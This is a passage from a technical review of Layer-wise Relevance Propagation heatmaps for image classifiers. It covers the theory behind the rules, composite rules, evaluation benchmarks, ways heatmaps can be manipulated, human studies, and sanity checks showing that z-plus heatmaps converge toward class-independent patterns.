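Sixt and Landgraf also object that the root points may lie where the expansion is not valid. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region, the set of inputs around x over which the gradient does not change. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root may lie, and nothing in the rules keeps the roots inside it. They computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. Every rule they tried put some of the roots outside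 the region. Some roots also gave exactly the same output as the original input, so they cannot explain that output.

Part of a reply is already in the 2015 paper, where Montavon and colleagues described c_k as only approximately constant. An approximation can be useful without a guarantee, and although one small untrained network is enough to refute a guarantee, it gives little evidence about the size of the error in trained networks. The objection that the theory permits too much is harder to answer. For a single neuron, choosing a root is equivalent to choosing a rule. Setting v_j = q_j / w_jk gives each input j a share q_j of the relevance, for any shares that add up to 1, provided that no weight is zero.

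The z-plus rule does not always use the nearest root without negative values, although requiring that root would determine which one to choose. For h₂, the w² root has no negative values and is closer to the input than the z-plus root, at a distance of 0.49 instead of 0.5. Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to a simpler path because the nearest permitted root can be hard to find.

The theory therefore mostly restates the rules, but it does show that the basic rule compares the input with one in which everything is switched off, while the z-plus rule compares it with one in which only the supporting inputs are weaker. The theory gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) cautiously calls the rules "heuristic" and adds that one can interpret them as a deep Taylor decomposition.

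### The basic rule is gradient times input

The basic rule corresponds to a root fixed at zero, so by Sixt and Landgraf's argument it should reduce to gradient times input. They credit Shrikumar and colleagues with noticing this equivalence in 2016. The proof is a few lines long for a ReLU network without biases.

The claim is that every neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is f and whose derivative is 1. Suppose it is also true of the neurons k in some layer, so that R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k. If neuron k is active, its activation a_k equals its sum z_k, and the two cancel:

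R_j←k = (a_j w_jk / z_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k = a_j · w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k.

An inactive neuron passes on no relevance, and no derivative passes through it either. Adding up over the active neurons gives

R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j,

where the last step is the chain rule. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and by repetition it holds at the pixels.

In the hand-worked network both hidden neurons are active, so near the given input the score is

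f = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 2.5x₂.

The gradient is (0, 2.5), and multiplying it by the input (1, 2) gives (0, 5), the same result as the basic rule. The cancellation still works with biases, as long as z_k includes them. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the equivalence also holds for networks with max-pooling layers.

This means that one ordinary backward pass and a multiplication produce the basic rule's heatmap, and that the heatmap has the weaknesses of the gradient. In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply and almost at random between two nearly identical inputs, which is called gradient shattering. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that LRP avoids gradient shattering because it does not rely on gradients. That cannot be true of the basic rule, or of the epsilon rule when ε is small, because the two rules then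 give nearly the same result.

### Different rules for different layers

The z-plus and alpha-beta rules produce smoother heatmaps in deep networks than the basic rule does, but the heatmaps can look similar for different classes. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both rules' problems with a photograph of a cat and a dog, using VGG-16 and the classes "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog". Applying the basic rule in every layer produced heatmaps cluttered with fine detail. Applying the alpha-beta rule in every layer produced cleaner heatmaps, but they highlighted much the same areas for the cat as for the dog.

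The choice of rule also depends on the network's depth. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but the z-plus rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

Practitioners responded with composite rules, which treat each part of the network differently. An early example comes from Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, who compared four networks that estimate age and gender from photographs of faces. They used three rules:

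- In the dense layers near the output they applied the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01, to represent the weighted sums there faithfully, including evidence against the class.
- In the convolutional layers they applied the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. They reasoned that the ReLUs in these layers already filter out weak activations.
- In some of the lowest layers they spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. The networks' filters ranged from 2 to 11 pixels in width, and even spreading made the heatmaps comparable in detail.

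Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the third option the flat rule. Because it ignores the pixel values, the result does not depend on which value counts as zero. Users can also choose how far up the network to apply it. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, applying it only at the pixels kept fine detail, while applying it throughout the convolutional layers gave a coarse map of the animal's location.

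A composite rule works because the dense and convolutional layers of an image network have different functions. There are only a few dense layers, so the gradient is unlikely to shatter there, and keeping the signs distinguishes evidence for one class from evidence for another. The many convolutional layers then pass this relevance down to the pixels. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the approach relies on convolution mixing little information between distant parts of the image.

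A simple composite rule for the hand-worked network applies the basic rule at the output and the z-plus rule below it. The hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ then receive relevances of 6 and −1. The z-plus rule splits the 6 into 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, and sends all of the −1 to x₁, which made the only positive contribution to h₂. In total, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 4. The z-plus rule doesn't create negative relevance, but it passes on the −1 it receives from the layer above.

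The gamma rule offers a gradual transition between the two. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives it as the basic rule with extra weight on positive connections:

R_j←k = a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_j a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) · R_k.

This is the basic rule when γ = 0, and it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. The same work reports that larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, make explanations more robust and bring them closer to Shapley values. A Shapley value is an input's average effect on the score over every possible order of adding the inputs.

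That tendency has limits. In the hand-worked network, with missing inputs set to zero, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 4.5. Setting γ = 0.25 in both layers gives 0.64 and 4.36, which is close. Setting γ = 1 gives 1.21 and 3.79, which is further from the Shapley values than the basic rule's 0 and 5.

### Normalisation layers

Some image networks of this period, including CaffeNet, contain local renormalisation layers, which weaken an activation when its neighbours are strong:

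y_k = a_k / (1 + q · Σ_i a_i²)^p,

with fixed constants q and p. This is not a weighted sum, so the usual rules do not apply. Montavon and colleagues, like Bach and colleagues before them, skipped the layer and passed all of y_k's relevance to a_k.

Binder and colleagues instead used a Taylor expansion that compares the actual activations with a case in which only a_k is active. Each neighbour then receives relevance proportional to the square of its activation, with the opposite sign to a_k's relevance because the neighbours suppressed a_k.

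They scored both treatments with their pixel-replacement test, in which lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the Taylor treatment improved the score from 37.1 to 35.5 with the epsilon rule at ε = 0.01, and from 56.1 to 53.8 with the alpha-beta rule. On ImageNet, it improved the score by 35.8 points with ε = 1 but worsened it by 2 points with the z-plus rule. The best treatment of a normalisation layer thus depends on the rule used in the other layers.

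Batch normalisation, common in later networks, is easier to handle. After training, it multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds another, so one can merge it into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer.

### Measuring the composite rules

By 2019 composite rules were common, but researchers justified them by how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested them on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They explained VGG-16's predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet's on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007.

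They calculated the share of each heatmap's positive relevance that fell inside the object's box. They then divided this share by the fraction of the image the box covered, to give more weight to small objects. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half the positive relevance, the score is 2. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 1.

| Rule | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
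|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha-beta rule in every layer, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z-plus rule in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The best composite rule came first on both networks. The basic rule beat the alpha-beta and z-plus rules on CaffeNet but came last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering in the deeper network.

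On VGG-16, the advantage of composite rules was less general than the paper's conclusion suggests. The composite rule with α = 1 scored practically the same as applying the alpha-beta rule in every layer. Without the adjustment for box size, this composite rule placed 69.0 per cent of the positive relevance inside the box, slightly less than the z-plus rule's 69.9 per cent. The best composite rule placed 71.4 per cent inside. Its lead was much clearer for objects that filled at most a quarter of the image, where it placed 39.7 per cent inside the box, compared with 33.2 per cent for the alpha-beta rule and 23.6 per cent for the basic rule.

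The test assumes that the networks recognise objects from the objects themselves. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the inside of the box or everything outside it. Covering the inside reduced the class score more, so the networks relied mainly on the object, but not necessarily on it alone. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a heatmap that correctly marks the water still scores lower. The heatmaps also explained the true class of each image, even when the network had predicted another, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not report separate results for wrong predictions. The test therefore doesn't show how well composite rules explain errors, which matter most in a safety analysis.

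### The user chooses the rules

Nothing in the network determines which rule to use in which layer. Samek and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that no single LRP rule suits all models and datasets. In 2019, LRP's developers advised inspecting the properties of the layers and asking the human "what kind of explanation is most understandable", as quoted by Sixt and Landgraf. This is reasonable advice for making a readable heatmap, but a user who follows it may prefer a heatmap that matches expectations to one that reveals an unexpected fault.

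Numerical tests do not settle which rule to use, because they can rank the rules differently. The epsilon rule did better than the alpha-beta rule in Binder and colleagues' pixel-replacement test. The alpha-beta rule does better on VGG-16 when the measure is the share of relevance inside the box, since Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave the same results as the basic rule.

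Two engineers who explain the same error in the same gaze network can therefore get different heatmaps without either making a mistake. They need to choose the rule for each layer before they look at the results. The same applies when a program compares the heatmaps, as in HUDD, because changing the rule can change which images look alike.

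## 2017 to 2022: tests with known answers, altered inputs and human users

Checking a heatmap requires a correct one to compare it with, and nobody has one for a trained image network. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) points out that producing one would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its output. People compute heatmaps because they lack that knowledge. Human judgement is a poor substitute because a correct heatmap may mark something nobody expected, such as the edge of a headrest.

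### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Pixel-flipping tests an explanation without needing a known correct answer, by measuring whether the score falls when the most relevant pixels are removed. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used a version for photographs to compare LRP with gradient maps and deconvolution. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the squares with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the score of the predicted class. The first 100 squares covered 15.7 per cent of the image. They tested 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, ImageNet, SUN397 and MIT Places, and repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

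Their measure is the average fall in the score over all steps:

A = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. Suppose the score is 10, and replacing one square lowers it by 4 and replacing another lowers it by 2. Starting with the more influential square gives falls of 0, 4 and 6, so A is 3.33. The opposite order gives 0, 2 and 6, and A is only 2.67. A better ranking therefore has a higher A.

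LRP had the highest values on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on MIT Places, which made its derivatives unreliable on pictures of another kind. LRP's heatmaps also compressed best, averaging 13 kilobytes as JPEG files on ImageNet, compared with 18 for deconvolution and 22 for gradient maps. The smaller files indicate less clutter, but they do not show that the heatmaps are more accurate, since a blank heatmap would compress even better.

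The gradient maps in this comparison used only the size of the derivative. The comparison omitted gradient times input, which nearly matches the epsilon rule when ε is small, so some of LRP's lead may come from multiplying by the pixel values. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) reports that LRP also identifies relevant words better than sensitivity analysis does, and its comparison likewise uses squared derivatives.

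A more general objection is that a photograph full of randomly coloured squares is unlike anything in the training data. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, warn that the network's response to such images may be unreliable. In a picture of an eye, for example, a coloured square on the eyelid creates four new edges. If the gaze score then falls, the new edges may have caused the drop, rather than the loss of the eyelid.

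A procedure called Remove and Retrain is meant to avoid this. Researchers replace the most relevant pixels of every training image with the average colour, train a new network on the damaged images, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels removed. Damaged images are no longer unusual inputs for the new network, but it isn't the network that the heatmaps explained. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) also cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which different removal tests ranked explanation methods inconsistently.

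### Two networks that always agree

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues built a test that needs no correct heatmap and no damaged images. They copied a network, shifted every input to the copy by a constant m, and cancelled the shift by changing only the copy's first-layer biases, from b to b − w·m. Suppose a first-layer neuron has a single input of 0.5, a weight of 2 and a bias of 1, so its sum is 2. With a shift of −1, the input becomes −0.5 and the bias becomes 3, so the sum is still 2. Both networks therefore give the same output for every image, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that the two heatmaps should also match.

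The test used a digit classifier with 98.3 per cent accuracy and a copy of it. Black was 0 and white was 1 in the original network's inputs, while the copy's inputs used −1 for black and 0 for white. The gradient maps were the same for both networks, but the heatmaps from LRP's basic rule differed. That rule assigned no relevance to the black background in the original network and none to the white strokes in the copy.

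A shift can differ from pixel to pixel, as long as it is the same for every image. Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift to make a heatmap show a hand-drawn cat. If ŝ is the desired heatmap and g is the gradient for a digit x, then the shift m = ŝ/g − x makes gradient times input equal ŝ. They limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmaps from gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP all showed the cat, although the network classified the digit exactly as before. A person would notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice a similar distortion in a heatmap for sound or text.

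The cause is the choice of zero, which programmers often make for convenience. The problem is confined to the first layer, because all hidden activations, and therefore the internal heatmaps, are identical in the two networks. LRP passes the test if the first layer uses the flat rule or the w² rule, which the shift does not affect. It also passes with the zᴮ rule if the limits l and h move with the pixels, because the shift then cancels out of every share.

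### A signal and a distractor

In a second paper, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested explanations on a linear model, where they could work out the answer by hand. Their data have two inputs:

x₁ = y + ε,

x₂ = ε.

Here y is the signal that the model should recover and ε is a distractor that varies independently of y. For example, one light sensor (x₁) could measure a lamp plus daylight, while another (x₂) measures daylight alone. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal, since x₁ − x₂ = y.

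Suppose the signal y is 0.5 and the distractor ε is 2. The inputs are then 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 2.5 and −2, which add up to 0.5 as conservation requires. But all of the signal is in the first input, x₁, so Kindermans and colleagues hold that the correct relevances are 0.5 and 0. If the distractor changes to −1, the inputs become −0.5 and −1. The output is still 0.5, but the basic rule now gives relevances of −0.5 and 1, so both signs have reversed.

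| Rule | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ when ε = 2 | When ε = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.5 and −2 | −0.5 and 1 |
| z-plus | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| w² | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

PatternAttribution is the remedy that Kindermans and colleagues propose. It estimates from data how each input varies with a neuron's output. For a linear neuron this pattern is

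a = cov(x, y) / var(y),

the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the example a = (1, 0), because x₂ is unrelated to y. Relevance is then weight times pattern times output, which leaves the distractor out.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that the same mechanism clutters heatmaps in deep networks. In the forward pass, each layer cancels distractors by adding positive and negative terms. In the backward pass, the basic rule separates those terms again, and the distractors reappear as noise. For VGG-16, learning the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. When the researchers replaced patches of ImageNet photographs with their average colour, the network's confidence fell much faster if they followed PatternAttribution's ranking of the patches than if they followed the basic rule's.

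Whether 0.5 and 0 is the right answer depends on what one wants to know. The second input carries no signal, but the model depends on it. If the daylight sensor fails and reports 0 while ε is 2, the output jumps from 0.5 to 2.5. An engineer doing a safety analysis has to know about that dependence, and PatternAttribution does not show it. The basic rule does, but its scores vary with the daylight even when the output does not. The linear example therefore shows that LRP does not locate the signal in the data, but it does not show that LRP is unfaithful to the model.

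### Questions with known answers

Arras, Osman and Samek wanted a realistic task in which the location of the evidence is known. They started from CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns one object, and the program that draws the scene can record exactly which pixels belong to it. The background is the same in all images, so it cannot reveal the answer.

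The benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or relating objects. The network has four convolutional layers for the image and a separate part that processes the question, and it answers 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. For correct answers, Arras and colleagues measured how well each heatmap matched the object's outline in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where the number of pixels taken equals the number in the object.

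| Method | Mass accuracy, simple questions | Rank accuracy, simple questions | Mass accuracy, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best variant | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| LRP, z-plus rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
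| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The figures for complex questions exclude counting questions, on which the network was weaker, and use only the objects that a question singles out. Grad-CAM, in the last row, sums the filter responses of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, and enlarges the result to image size.

LRP's best variant used the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the zᴮ rule at the pixels. Relevance that missed the object in question mostly landed on other objects, since 96 per cent of the total lay on some object. To check their assumption that the network bases its answer on the right object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.90 on simple questions that the network answered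 with near certainty.

These figures are favourable because Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the benchmark itself. Somebody explaining a new network has no known correct answers to guide that choice. The choice of variant mattered a great deal. LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer, and integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the comparison image was black. Still, LRP's z-plus rule beat the tuned version of every other method without any special treatment of the input layer.

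Mass accuracy also favours heatmaps with a few strong peaks. Arras and colleagues tried ten formulas for combining a pixel's three colour channels, and squaring the values before adding them worked best for this measure. If two pixels have relevances of 3 and 1, the larger holds 75 per cent of the total before squaring and 90 per cent afterwards. The figure of 0.85 is therefore the share of squared relevance that falls on the object, not the share of LRP's original relevance. LRP also scores highest on rank accuracy, which avoids this problem.

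The z-plus rule succeeded here, but in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' photograph similar rules marked much the same areas for the cat and the dog. Arras and colleagues' explanation is that an image classifier detects all the features in a picture and only determines at the end which class they favour, whereas in CLEVR the question influences the hidden layers much earlier. The activations themselves therefore depend on which object matters. The benchmark doesn't test whether a heatmap for the answer "metal" would differ from one for the answer "rubber". Its ranking also conflicts with other tests. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did well here but no better than chance in Remove and Retrain, and tests that randomise a network's weights favoured Grad-CAM, which came last here.

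### Heatmaps made to order

All these tests take the image as given. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone who can alter the image can choose its heatmap. They took a photograph x of, say, a dog, and a target heatmap hᵗ, such as that of a cat in another photograph. They then searched for an altered photograph x′ that minimises

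‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the heatmap and g the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, the second holds the output in place, and γ sets the balance between them. The search changes the pixels in many small steps, starting from the original photograph.

The researchers attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, using 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs for each. One was LRP, with the zᴮ rule at the pixels and the z-plus rule elsewhere. For every method, the new heatmap closely resembled the target, while the change to the photograph was hard to see. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

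Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the network's function. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output alone, but if the surface bends sharply, the gradient swings round. ReLU networks have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. A network with two inputs and one ReLU is enough to show the effect:

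f = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Its output is the larger of the two inputs. At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). The basic rule gives the same two results, so changing each input by 0.01 moves all the relevance from one input to the other.

The proposed remedy is to round off the edges. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the heatmap on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

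softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β.

A large β makes this function almost identical to ReLU, and a small β makes it bend more gradually. In the example, β = 1 turns both gradients into roughly (0.5, 0.5). For gradient maps, the researchers proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most β times a constant times the distance along the surface. They did not prove this for LRP, but in their experiments a lower β restored the original LRP heatmaps too. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed heatmap directly, but with less success. The smoothed heatmap also explains the smoothed copy of the network, which may not behave exactly like the network in the car.

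Such an attack requires the network's weights and control over individual pixels, so an engineer testing a gaze detector need not expect one from the camera. Ordinary noise is more likely, and it changes LRP heatmaps comparatively little. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added weak random noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and correlated the heatmaps before and after, where 1 means a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input and 0.91 for LRP with the z-plus rule. They then trained a network with softplus functions and penalties on large weights and curvature. This raised the correlation to 0.73 for the gradient and 0.98 for LRP, but applying these measures too strongly reduced the network's accuracy.

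Stability alone does not show that an explanation is faithful. In the two-input network, the z-plus rule assigns a relevance of 0.01 to x₁ and 0.99 to x₂ at (1, 0.99), and assigns all the relevance to x₂ at (0.99, 1). The explanation hardly changes between these inputs, but at (1, 0.99) a small change in x₂ has no effect on the output.

Researchers have also manipulated heatmaps by changing the network itself. Dombrowski and colleagues describe work in which researchers altered a network's weights so that it kept its outputs on realistic images but produced whatever heatmaps they wanted. A carmaker that receives only heatmaps from a supplier could not detect this.

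### Do heatmaps help people find faults?

A faithful heatmap is of little use in a safety analysis if engineers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately built faults into networks to test both the heatmaps and the people reading them. In one test, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network matched 97 per cent of them to the animal paired with that background in training, which showed that it had learned the background.

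The heatmaps did reveal this. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal heatmap that marks only the background, using a similarity index on which a perfect match scores 1 and a random heatmap scores almost 0. LRP had no particular advantage over the two gradient-based methods. The epsilon rule scored 0.65 and a composite LRP rule 0.69, against 0.62 for the gradient and 0.70 for integrated gradients.

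Wrong labels in the training data were harder to spot. The researchers flipped a tenth of the labels, trained a network, and compared its heatmaps for the mislabelled images with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so an engineer could hardly tell from a heatmap that an image had been mislabelled.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for sale. The heatmaps came from the gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Median ratings were 4, 3 and 4 respectively for a sound network, and 2, 3 and 2 for the network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the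 latter's heatmaps did not mark what they had expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the network with wrong training labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 1 and 2, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

No participant saw an LRP heatmap, so the study is only indirect evidence about LRP. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study that did use LRP, by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020). The heatmaps helped participants understand an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images. This is discouraging for safety analysis, which studies past errors to anticipate others.

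The participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study also had an easier task than an engineer, because they knew what a dog classifier ought to look at and the fault was conspicuous. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), distinguishes confirming a suspicion about what a network wrongly relies on from discovering an unexpected fault. Heatmaps and similar explanations have often worked for the first task but seem to work less well for the second. An engineer who suspects that reflections on glasses mislead the gaze network can look for relevance on the reflections. Without that suspicion, the engineer may mistake the same bright patch for part of the eye.

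## 2018 to 2025: whether the heatmap depends on the decision it explains

If a heatmap explains a network's decision, it should change when the weights behind that decision change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the last layer down to the first and computing a new heatmap at each step. It also tested randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained. A heatmap that stays the same throughout is useless for debugging, because it looks the same for a network that has learned nothing.

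The largest network tested was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights were randomised in 17 blocks. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation gave practically the same heatmap at every step. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a programming error had exaggerated this result for the early layers, though guided backpropagation also failed their version of the test. Its heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network.

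For gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the pixel scores. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which do not depend on the weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

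"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the training images, which is possible only by memorising them. The heatmaps from gradient times input still showed the shape of the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations. The paper did not test LRP, but it noted that LRP's epsilon rule approximates gradient times input.

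### A product of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues applied the test to LRP, found that several of its rules fail, and worked out why. For a given image, the z-plus rule takes relevance through a layer by multiplying it by a matrix Z. Column k of this matrix lists the shares that neuron k sends to the neurons below. Going through all n layers means multiplying by all n matrices:

R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_n · r.

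Here R is the heatmap and r is the starting relevance, which contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes. Choosing a different class changes only r. Randomising the last layer changes only r and Z_n, because the activations below that layer do not depend on it.

These matrices have no negative entries, and multiplying many of them together makes the columns of the product more alike. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The left neuron then sends 70 per cent of its relevance to the left neuron below, and the right neuron sends 40 per cent there. The table compares the results when all the relevance starts on the left and when it all starts on the right.

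| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | 0.0081 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two results by 0.3. Both approach (0.571, 0.429), and after enough layers nobody could tell from the results where the relevance started.

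A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column c. Multiplying such a matrix by any starting relevance gives a multiple of c. Because the z-plus rule conserves relevance, the multiplier is the class score. The heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" therefore differ only in the score that multiplies c, and scaling them for display removes that difference. The pattern c still depends on the image and on the weights of the lower layers, so the heatmap can trace an object in the picture convincingly.

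Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if they have no non-zero entry in the same position, which here means that the neurons they represent send relevance to entirely different neurons. To prove the result, they track the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Each further multiplication replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones. These mixtures lie between the old columns, so the angle cannot grow, and under the theorem's conditions it shrinks to zero.

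In one excluded case, the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron passes all its relevance to a single neuron below, and adding layers never mixes the relevance of the two. Convolutional layers partly resemble this case because neurons at distant positions share no inputs. Relevance therefore mixes quickly among the filters at one position and more slowly across the image.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters too. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices modelled on the layers of VGG-16, treating each filter as if it covered a single position. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the differences between the columns' directions were too small for the computer's number format to represent.

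### Nearly the same heatmap for a cat and a dog

Sixt and colleagues then examined three trained networks, using 200 validation images for each. These were a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. For one photograph, VGG-16's z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked almost identical, and subtracting one from the other left very little.

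To check this on more images, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The similarity was very close to 1 for the rules that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. Randomising VGG-16's weights from the top separated the methods in the same way, and the heatmaps from converging rules hardly changed even when the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

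They also measured convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, u and v, passed both down, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer:

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖).

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. In the two-neuron example, it rises from 0 at the start to 0.84 after one layer and 0.9999 after four. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine for the z-plus rule exceeded 0.999999. Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine separately for each position in convolutional layers. A high value in these layers therefore shows that the filters' relative shares have converged, but not that the whole heatmap has. The comparison of classes covers the whole heatmap.

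| Rule | Does the backward pass converge to rank one? |
|---|---|
| z-plus | Yes, by the theorem and in all three networks |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in the experiments |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16, with noisier heatmaps |
| Basic | No, because it equals gradient times input |

When β is above zero, the alpha-beta rule's matrices contain negative numbers, so the theorem does not cover it and the evidence is experimental. The epsilon rule with a small ε should behave like the basic rule, since the two give nearly the same heatmap. The gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows, so it should converge when γ is very large. PatternAttribution, designed to remove the noise in the basic rule's heatmaps, also converged, but more slowly than the z-plus rule.

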